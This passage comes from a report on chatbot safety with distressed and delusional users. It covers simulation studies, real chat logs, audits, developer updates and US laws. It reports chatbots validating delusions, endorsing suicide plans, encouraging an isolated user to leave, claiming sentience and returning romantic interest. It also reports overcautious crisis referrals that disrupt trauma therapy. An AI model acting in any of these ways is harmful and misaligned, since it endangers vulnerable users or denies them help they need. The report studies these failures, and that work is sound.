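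Another language model played each person in conversations of 16 turns. The person began with casual requests, became mildly distressed, and then became so distressed that it disrupted their daily life. In the last four turns, the harm phase, they showed signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone else. Each delusional conversation had a matching one with the same opening turns, in which the same person went through the same stages of distress without the delusion.

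The researchers ran these conversations with six models. The table gives average scores for enabling harm during the harm phase, on the same 0 to 2 scale as in the medication example, where 0 is safest.

| Model | Replies with a safety intervention, distress only | Replies with a safety intervention, delusion | Harm enablement, distress only | Harm enablement, delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
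| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 71% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42% | 12% | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 6% | 0.67 | 1.29 |

These figures combine three schedules on which the person's distress grew at different speeds, but the speed made no detectable difference. On the schedule that gave every stage four turns, OLMo's rate of safety interventions fell from 37.2% without a delusion to 8.3% with one. During the harm phase, when the person was describing danger, OLMo intervened at least once in 66% of the distress-only conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. In most of the delusional conversations, OLMo never pointed the person towards help during those four turns.

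One pair of conversations featured a school principal with suicidal thoughts. In the conversation without a delusion, the principal spoke vaguely about stepping away from work, family and life, and OLMo suggested talking to a friend, a counsellor or a mental-health professional. In the conversation with a delusion, the principal announced a specific plan and described it as obedience to God. Although this was a clearer warning, OLMo gave a more dangerous reply, saying that the choice was rooted in faith and that God was with them.

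To find out whether the models had missed the distress, Aquilina and colleagues had the four open models rate it before each reply. In the last four turns, the models rated 93.6% to 100% of the distress-only messages and 88.1% to 99.4% of the delusional ones at the highest level. The researchers call the difference between these ratings and the models' replies the recognition-intervention gap.

The models rated distress only in runs that instructed them to, so the ratings don't show whether they recognised it before replying in the ordinary runs. But in the runs with ratings, the models received their own ratings before writing their replies, and many of those replies were still unsafe.

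GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely avoided the problem. In the delusional conversations, they endorsed a delusion or failed to challenge it in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for the larger Llama model and 53% to 61% for the other three. In one conversation, a user who had been hurting herself refused to call anyone because she wanted to be understood, not fixed. GPT-5.5 showed non-collusive empathy by telling her that it could understand this without agreeing that she should keep hurting herself. It gave her a way to accept help on her own terms by suggesting that she start a call to a crisis line by saying she didn't want advice, only someone to stay with her.

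Claude Haiku 4.5 was equally safe, but the judge model rated it as more dismissive than GPT-5.5, at 0.71 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, though human raters often disagreed about tone. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the two companies' training data explains much of their models' advantage over the open ones, but they couldn't test this because the companies don't publish that data.

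The people in these conversations were simulated, with instructions to respond to validation with excitement and never correct the chatbot's claims about itself. This made them persistent, whereas a real person might waver. Two raters with clinical training confirmed that the messages usually expressed the intended distress, but their ratings matched the simulation's labels for delusion less closely. None of the simulated people had a persecutory delusion like Stein-Erik Soelberg's.

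The automated judge is less of a worry, because its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators and the main findings held when a different model did the judging. The contrast between matched conversations is therefore more reliable than any single rate. The worst results come from small open models, which anyone can download and build into a product. These results do not describe the leading chatbots of December 2026.

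### Accepted premises

A chatbot can accept a delusion without praising it. If a user writes "You chose to reveal yourself to me" and the chatbot asks how that felt, it has treated the event as real. Aquilina and colleagues asked whether the missing interventions were more closely linked to this kind of acceptance or to emotional validation.

GPT-5.4 labelled the replies in 50 matched pairs of conversations, using the categories from ELEPHANT, the benchmark for social sycophancy. For each turn in the harm phase, the researchers counted how many turns in a row the chatbot had just shown a particular behaviour, then correlated that number with whether it made a safety intervention. A correlation of 1 or −1 is perfect, and 0 means no linear relationship.

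| Behaviour in the preceding turns | Correlation with intervening, distress only | Correlation with intervening, delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's premises | +0.26 | −0.44 |
| Emotional validation | about −0.33 | about −0.33 |
| Hedging instead of giving clear guidance | +0.18 | +0.42 |

Accepting the user's premises was the only factor whose link to intervention reversed between distress-only and delusional conversations. Accepting that a miserable user has been through a break-up does no harm and may make it easier to suggest support. But if a user believes that the chatbot is guiding them towards a divine purpose, accepting this leaves little reason to mention a doctor. After at least four accepting turns in a row, the chatbots intervened in 60% of distress-only turns but only 24% of delusional ones.

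Aquilina and colleagues call the suspected mechanism "narrative debt", meaning that every premise the chatbot leaves unchallenged makes it harder to break with the story later. In one conversation, a student who thought Qwen was sentient said they had stopped going to meals and preferred to stay in the dark talking to it. Qwen answered that this wasn't isolation but "intention". Four turns later the student described hurting themselves, and Qwen called the pain a boundary. Qwen never made a safety intervention, and in the last turn, when the student was packing to leave for somewhere remote, it encouraged them to go.

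Long runs of emotional validation were correlated with fewer interventions in both kinds of conversation, so validation may still contribute to failures generally without explaining why delusional conversations go worse.

The correlation also covers all six models together. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku rarely accepted a delusional premise and nearly always intervened, while Qwen and OLMo did the opposite, so differences between the models could account for much of the correlation. A stronger test would insert an early challenge to the delusion in half of one model's conversations, then compare the model's responses in the harm phase with and without the challenge. Aquilina and colleagues did not run such a test, and they present narrative debt as a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots' earlier messages strongly influenced their later ones in real delusional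 conversations.

### Eight ways of prompting the models

Aquilina and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing what the four open models did before each reply. In six of the eight versions, the model first wrote an assessment, a recommendation or a summary, which the software added to the instructions for the reply. Another version had a fixed instruction to take care with vulnerable users, and the baseline had only a short instruction to be concise and natural. The table gives averages across the four models. The scores for belief validation and enabling harm cover the whole delusional conversation, while the intervention rates cover only the harm phase.

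| What the model did first | Belief validation, delusion (0 to 2) | Harm enablement, delusion (0 to 2) | Interventions, distress only | Interventions, delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.88 | 0.49 | 47% | 36% |
| Recommended how to reply | 0.88 | 0.50 | 46% | 34% |
| Assessed distress | 0.83 | 0.45 | 58% | 38% |
| Assessed distress and recommended how to reply | 0.75 | 0.39 | 58% | 43% |
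| Assessed delusion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 47% | 39% |
| Assessed delusion and recommended how to reply | 0.60 | 0.33 | 58% | 45% |
| Followed a fixed safety instruction | 0.75 | 0.40 | 53% | 40% |
| Summarised the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 41% | 28% |

Assessing distress made replies safer only when there was no delusion. The researchers' statistical model expresses this with odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. In distress-only conversations, the assessment multiplied the odds of a worse score for enabling harm by 0.36. With a delusion, a further factor of 2.69 applied:

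$$0.36 \times 2.69 \approx 0.97$$

Almost none of the benefit remained. One likely reason is that the usual response to distress is to listen and validate, which is risky when the person's account of events is delusional. In one example, a user who believed the chatbot was sentient had stopped eating. The model correctly assessed the distress and recommended an empathetic reply that validated the user's emotions and encouraged them to seek help if necessary. The actual reply omitted the encouragement to seek help, affirmed that the user's connection with the screen was real, and dismissed their hunger. In delusional conversations, only 3.7% of the recommendations that followed a distress assessment contained any term related to delusion.

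The rating scale may also have contributed to this failure. Its top level, "moderate", covered both a person who was losing sleep and a person who intended to die. The model could explain the difference in its written reasoning, but the label understated the danger.

The version that assessed the delusion and then recommended a reply worked best. It was the only one that significantly reduced belief validation in the delusional conversations compared with the baseline. In one example, a woman believed that God had chosen her to rescue her mother from a care facility. Qwen called her a guardian and encouraged her when it had no assessment, but with the assessment it acknowledged her love for her mother and urged her to speak to a mental-health professional before doing anything irreversible.

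Even this version raised the intervention rate in delusional conversations only to 45%, slightly below the rate the same models reached in distress-only conversations with no help. The delusion-specific improvement was statistically significant with the second judge but not with the original one. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that the simulated person reacts to each reply, so the conversations diverge. This weakens the comparison, because by the harm phase the different versions are no longer answering the same messages.

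The method depends on the model detecting the delusion, which some models did unreliably. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages. Llama 3.1 8B detected most of them but also wrongly flagged 62% of the messages in distress-only conversations. For example, it flagged a worried daughter as having a messianic delusion because she wanted to treat her mother with sage and lavender oil instead of the hospital's medicines. She was not delusional, though her plan was medically unwise and a leaflet about those medicines would have been useful. Llama questioned her beliefs and offered her little comfort.

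These results partly support the claim that reliable sources are nearly enough, because adding text to the prompt changed how the models treated deluded users. But it had to be the right text, and a retriever that matched a user's distress might return advice to listen and validate. To find guidance on psychosis instead, the system would first have to recognise the delusion, which OLMo usually failed to do even when asked. Aquilina and colleagues did not test retrieval, so nobody knows how well it would have worked in these conversations.

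### Logs of real conversations

Simulated conversations are shorter and tidier than the ones that have hurt people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line, a support organisation. The median conversation had only 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained most of the material. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

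The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages for context. On a sample of 560 messages, it matched the human majority 78% of the time. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had coded as suicidal or violent and removed the ones it had miscoded, which left 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones.

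After the suicidal messages, the chatbots acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They acknowledged feelings more often than they directed people to safety, as the chatbots in *TherapyProbe* had. The chatbots did worse when users expressed violent thoughts, discouraging violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures, 33.3% and 17%, for how often they encouraged it.

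The researchers also used the logs to estimate how many more messages would follow each message, allowing for how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to run longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

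This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way. A declaration of love may keep someone talking, but a person falling in love with a chatbot would probably have kept talking anyway. The researchers say their study can't separate the two explanations.

The logs also cannot show how common such conversations are. The participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. People who talked to a chatbot for months without harm are missing, so we can't tell whether they would have seen fewer declarations of love. The simulations at least have matched controls for comparing rates. The logs are better evidence that the behaviour in the simulations also occurs with real people, in conversations far longer than 16 turns.

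### Whether length itself weakens safeguards

OpenAI has acknowledged that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes an August 2025 post in which the company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchanges accumulate. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

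OpenAI's admission is credible because the company can see its own chats and had little to gain from describing such a weakness while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death. But OpenAI gave no figures, so the admission doesn't show how many messages it takes for the weakness to appear or how often this happens. The example resembles the Raine family's allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam crisis resources and then went on helping him.

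The evidence that longer conversations cause these failures is indirect. *Lost in Delusion* compared conversations that differed in content but all lasted 16 turns, with the harm phase always in the last four. The chat-log study measured what came before long conversations, and did not compare a chatbot's replies to similar disclosures made early and late in a conversation. In *TherapyProbe*, the patient's messages came later and were less direct than those in the single-message test, so either change could have caused the failures.

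Length alone doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In the distress-only conversations of *Lost in Delusion*, chatbots intervened more often as the person's distress grew. With a delusional user, Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened in 67% of replies at the first sign of mild distress and in almost all of them by turn eight. The content of the earlier messages seems to matter at least as much as their number. When a chatbot has already disagreed with a delusion several times, that history supports disagreeing again.

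OpenAI has since treated slowly emerging risk as a separate problem. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect danger from subtle or changing cues across a conversation.

### Why a check of single claims misses the pattern

A grounding score can cover a whole conversation as well as a single reply. If $S_t$ is the set of checkable claims in the chatbot's reply at turn $t$, and $V_t$ is the set of those that the sources support, the score for $n$ turns is

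$$F_{\text{conversation}}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|V_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|S_t|}$$

A reply that only validates a feeling adds zero to both sums, so twelve in a row leave the score unchanged. The order of the replies doesn't affect the score either. A chatbot that mentioned a crisis line at the start, when the user was only asking for film recommendations, and never mentioned help again would get the same score as one that made the same statement when the user first said they wanted to die.

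The formula doesn't include the user's messages. "It's understandable to feel that way" is a reasonable reply to someone who has had a bad day, but it misses a warning if the person has just said that their family would be better off without them. A check that compares the reply only with documents has to give the same result in both cases.

A stricter check that fails every unsupported sentence would flag the validation, but from the first turn, before anything had gone wrong. To detect a spiral, software has to track what the user has disclosed, how the chatbot has responded and what it has left out. Even the automated judges in these studies did only part of this. The judge in *Lost in Delusion* was given at most three earlier turns, and the researchers found the longer pattern by counting GPT-5.4's labels over consecutive turns.

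Grounding could still interrupt some of these patterns early if a false factual claim helps start them. In the real logs, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. A system that had to support such claims with technical documentation would have made far fewer of them, and users might then have had less reason to fall in love with the chatbot or believe it had chosen them.

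*Lost in Delusion* includes a good example of a factual correction by Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude had mentioned a contract clause before a cybersecurity consultant asked for it, and he took this as a sign that Claude was conscious. Claude explained that the clause was standard in that kind of work, an answer that a document about such contracts could support. The explanation removed the evidence for his belief before the belief had grown. He then offered as new evidence that no machine would have written about his exhaustion with such care, and Claude had to disagree again, this time without a document it could cite.

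The open models did worst with people who believed they had a divine mission. OLMo's average score for validating these users' beliefs was 1.45 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.07 for users who thought they were in a relationship with it and 0.77 for those who thought it was sentient. Technical documentation can contradict a chatbot's claim to be conscious, but it does not cover whether God has called someone to make a sacrifice.

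## What reduces relational harm, and by how much

Developers can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its sources. They can retrain the model on better replies, pass a sensitive conversation to another model, alert someone the user knows, or bring in a human. OpenAI has tried some form of all four and has published figures for the first two.

### Retraining on better replies

OpenAI's largest published gains come from its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model to follow them, and measured how often it still fell short. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

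| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in actual use, compared with the August GPT-5 | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August GPT-5 | Automated test score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

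In the first column, a poor reply doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guides. OpenAI also built its automated tests around hard cases that earlier models had handled badly, so a model trained on the same guides was likely to do much better on them. The clinicians' figures are a stricter test. If GPT-4o gave 50 poor replies to a set of difficult conversations, a 39% reduction would still leave about 30. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so whether some of those 30 are poor is a matter of opinion.

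The same update is the closest thing to a direct test of whether behaviour toward vulnerable users depends on factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on both behaviour and accuracy. The score for avoiding prohibited replies to people with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 0.273 to 0.926. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

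By OpenAI's standards, the model responded to these users far better without becoming more accurate. SimpleQA tests general knowledge, and a model with retrieved documents would score differently. OpenAI didn't test whether better sources would also have helped. The comparison still shows that a developer can greatly change this behaviour without improving the model's factual accuracy.

One of OpenAI's sample replies shows that the new behaviour still uses facts. A user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the fear, then tells them, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests slow breathing, a doctor or a trusted friend, and a crisis line. The reply combines non-collusive empathy with a factual denial that any medical reference would support. The chatbot asks what frightens the user most only at the end, whereas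 a psychiatrist might have asked more before contradicting the belief.

### Later models

Improvement since then has been uneven. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest Claude models replied appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests involving clear risk, up from 97.2% for an earlier model, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. Six months later, Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm.

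Anthropic largely dealt with those regressions by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives in the company's own app. This supports the view that the right text in the prompt is nearly enough. But the change doesn't cover products that other companies build on the same model, because those companies write their own system prompts and may leave such instructions out.

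The next model had similar trouble with harmful requests in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than recent Claude models gave, and the instructions on claude.ai again helped. Anthropic also noted that Claude Opus 5's replies were too long and detailed in some conversations about harm reduction. Grounding wouldn't fix this, because a better-informed reply can be even longer.

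OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the danger. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI also found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings.

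Both companies wrote and graded these tests themselves. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test questions change. The difference between the 92% from October 2025 and a figure from September 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

### Passing the conversation to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. The company's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), was that its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently. By October, OpenAI had also retrained its models, widened access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. The fall in poor replies in actual use was measured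 with all these changes in place, so we can't tell how much rerouting contributed.

Outside evidence gives little reason to think that extra reasoning by itself makes replies safer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 at its default setting and at high reasoning on real conversations with delusional users. High reasoning lowered the rate of delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points and of replies suggesting a personal bond by 2.3 points, but either difference could be due to chance. In a large Qwen model, the reasoning sometimes contributed to unsafe replies, often justifying them by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing.

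Rerouting a crisis conversation to a second model may help because that model's developer trained it better, and a fixed crisis message has raised safety scores in a system with retrieval. But rerouting depends on software detecting the distress. The user may also find that the chatbot's manner changes just after they confide in it.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a related measure for danger that becomes clear only across several conversations. A separate model writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. The summaries helped GPT-5.5 Instant give 39% more safe replies across conversations in difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's updates also improved safe replies within single long conversations, by 50% for suicide and self-harm but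 only 16% for harm to others.

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and the second would leave far fewer people with a dangerous reply.

Safety summaries work much like retrieval, except that they give the model information about the user instead of the world. This adds personal context that a drug leaflet lacks. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality, so some contained mistakes. A mistake about someone's state of mind could affect the model's later replies.

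### Alerting someone the user knows

OpenAI's alerts go directly to someone the user knows, rather than relying on the user to follow a chatbot's suggestion to call a friend. The company first offered them to parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults, who can nominate one other adult. That person has a week to accept.

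When monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to look at the case within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and advice on checking in, but does not quote the chat.

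Human review matters because people in this kind of danger are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of those active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in every million. Suppose, as an invented example, that software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so the share of correct flags would be

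$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350+9{,}985}\approx 0.12$$

About seven in eight alerts would then be mistaken if no one checked them. Checking reduces privacy, because trained reviewers may read a flagged conversation, as OpenAI tells its users. Some people will say less to a chatbot if they know that a stranger might read the conversation and a relative might hear of it, but nobody has published how many.

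The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages while his parents knew nothing, and the alerts address that failure. They would do little in some other cases. An adult has to set up Trusted Contact in advance, and someone whom a chatbot has already turned against their family is unlikely to nominate a relative. The alerts also respond only to self-harm, and nothing in the published accounts of Allan Brooks's delusion suggests that he would have triggered one.

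### Handing over to a human

The reviewers in this system decide whether to send a message but don't join the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI described a separate process for threats against other people, in which reviewers could refer an imminent danger to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time, out of concern for users' privacy.

None of these steps puts the user in touch with a trained counsellor. The user still has to call or text a crisis line, and may not have the energy or may have decided that such lines don't help. A direct transfer to a counsellor would remove the need to call or text, but it would require the user's consent and many more counsellors, working in many languages. OpenAI's reports contain no measurement of such a transfer, so any estimate of its benefit in a chatbot conversation is a guess based on the effects of human contact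 elsewhere.

### What outside audits found

In 2026, three independent groups tested chatbots in different ways. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and tries to provoke a failure in the chatbot. Each simulated user had one of five conditions, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a belief or approve a risky act. The researchers tested nine chatbots three times on each of the 30 combinations, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

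A judge model scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok got worse. Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania.

Claude models played both the user and the judge, which might have favoured Claude. When Weilnhammer and colleagues gave both roles to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. That is still low, but they reran only Claude this way, so comparing it with GPT-5's earlier 3.02 means comparing scores from different judges. The judge's scores correlated with those of 27 clinicians at 0.49, slightly better than the clinicians' scores correlated with one another. This supports using the judge, though it also suggests that experts agree only to a limited extent on what a bad reply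 is.

SIM-VAIL also includes an experiment that other studies of delusional conversations lacked. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the same chatbot continue. They compared this with a continuation from the original reply. The chatbot's next replies were safer after the replacement, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured. A chatbot's bad reply therefore helps cause its later bad replies. Aquilina and colleagues suspected this mechanism when they wrote about narrative debt.

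The effect was modest, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one changed the reply more, but developers can't do that. Software that catches and rewrites one reply would therefore help, but it would not fix a conversation in which the user keeps pressing.

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from 589 excerpts of real conversations, taken from the logs used in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The excerpts come from 18 people and are usually about 20 messages long. The researchers asked a newer model to reply to each of the user's messages, and a judge model checked each reply for one of 16 behaviours. The table gives the percentage of replies with each kind of behaviour.

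| Who wrote the reply | Sycophantic | Delusional | Suggests a personal bond | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the original conversation | 62.2 | 86.2 | 67.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 35.5 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21 | 15.6 | 11.1 | under 1 |

GPT-5.4 should be compared with GPT-4o's second attempt, shown in the second row. The researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new attempt would look better, even one by the same model. Compared with that second attempt, GPT-5.4 reduced delusional replies by more than two thirds. It also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, up from 25.0% in the original conversations.

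Other models improved less, or only in some respects. Grok 4.20 still gave delusional replies about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a personal bond in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B was among the least sycophantic and least delusional models, yet it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time.

DelusionEval also provides firmer evidence that long conversations weaken safeguards. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after 41.1% of suicidal messages, up from 30.0%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for the chatbot's earlier behavior in the conversation. OpenAI had reported that its October 2025 model was over 95% reliable in long conversations, but its published chart covers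 users asking for instructions, and withholding instructions is easier than talking someone out of harm.

The sample was small, at eighteen people, and the tested models had to continue from another chatbot's replies, which they might never have written. But GPT-4o behaved worse in the original conversations than in the rerun. Selection explains some of that difference, and memory and other features of the real product may explain the rest. If so, tests like this one understate the danger.

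The third audit tested finished products, including companion apps, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on the public versions of six products. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. A judge model marked harmful behaviours, which the researchers call red flags.

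Five or more red flags appeared in 10.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5 and 35.8% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure was 76.7% for the companion app Replika, 82.5% for Grok 4.3, and between 85.0% and 92.5% for three characters on Character.AI. The character called Therapist was the worst of the three. The next table shows how the average number of red flags changed when the person moved from thoughts to plans.

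| Chatbot | Red flags per conversation, suicidal thoughts | Red flags per conversation, suicidal plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, Therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 10.6 | 21.2 |

As the danger became more explicit, GPT-5.5 responded more carefully, while the companion apps became much more harmful. The companion apps responded sympathetically to people with suicidal thoughts but referred them to crisis services in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. Grok recognised the risk properly in 85% of conversations but still did a great deal of harm.

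Even the two safest products had at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations. Some of those flags may be the judge's mistakes, because the six experts who reviewed the audit checked its definitions but not the verdicts on transcripts. The nine harmful behaviours include validating harmful beliefs, glorifying suicide and taking the place of human contact, and none is defined by a factual error. Because the researchers chose these definitions, the audit can't show what share of harm is factual. It does show large differences between products that a grounding score wouldn't measure.

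All three audits found safer behaviour in recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found Grok among the worst. None of them covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and the only results available here for those two models are the developers' own.

### When more intervention does harm

A developer could raise these scores by making a chatbot offer reassurance and a crisis line whenever it detects distress. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested that response in prolonged exposure, where it is usually wrong. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients relive a memory aloud, often in the present tense, until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who interrupts to soothe them may strengthen the habit of avoidance that the treatment is meant to break.

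Four models replied to 250 moments from simulated sessions of this kind. In one moment, a patient describes sitting in a car after a crash, facing oncoming traffic. The reference reply is a brief request for the patient to rate their distress. Qwen 3.5 told the patient that they were safe in the room and asked them to breathe slowly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and added a crisis line. When another patient recalled a hostage situation, Gemini told them to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

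Judge models flagged 274 cases in which a crisis line or emergency service intruded on an exercise. For three of the models, 34% to 42% of replies contained the words "you are safe". Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, which a test of empathy would reward, but at the highest severity three models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness.

The models also faltered in exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy that involve questioning a distorted thought. When Suhas and colleagues made the thoughts more severe, one model's completion of the exercises fell from 92% to 71%. A chatbot that abandons the exercise because the thought is severe doesn't help a patient who wants to question the thought that they deserve to suffer.

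The title claims more than the experiment proves. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare a model before and after it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has had safety training, brought up crisis services intrusively only twice and scored 0.72 for appropriateness at the highest severity. This suggests that the cause is poorly targeted training. The highest level also contained just six scenarios, and a model had sorted them. The model put the remembered hostage situation under "imminent risk", confusing memory with reality just as the researchers criticise Gemini for doing. The judges agreed poorly on what was appropriate, and their ratings of false reassurance were no more consistent than chance.

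Whether a reply is right depends on the person's situation, and this matters for every measure in this section. The same reply can be right for a person alone at night who describes a crash as if it were happening, and wrong for a patient who has agreed to do this in treatment. A rule that counts crisis referrals will give the reply the same score in both cases. Interventions also involve trade-offs. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that a warmer chatbot may encourage fewer dangerous acts but more dependence.

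### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate chatbots in crisis conversations, and their laws concentrate on referral. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, a category it defines broadly enough that it may include general-purpose products. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

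New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. It also requires them to remind users regularly that the companion is not human.

Illinois took another approach in August 2025 with a law restricting who may provide therapy. Companies may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The law doesn't specify how a general-purpose chatbot should respond when a user who came for homework help mentions suicide.

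None of the three laws requires a chatbot's statements to rest on accurate sources. California's comes closest to a standard of evidence. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, but this rule doesn't cover what the chatbot tells people. A chatbot could therefore comply while giving poor information about a medicine. The laws also do little to address harms that build up slowly. A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is a machine might have weakened some users' belief that it loved them, but no provision forbids a chatbot to agree with a delusion or criticise a user's family.

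Starting in July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count could mislead because it would include referrals like those OpenAI cites in the Raine case, regardless of what the chatbot wrote next.

### What happens to users afterwards

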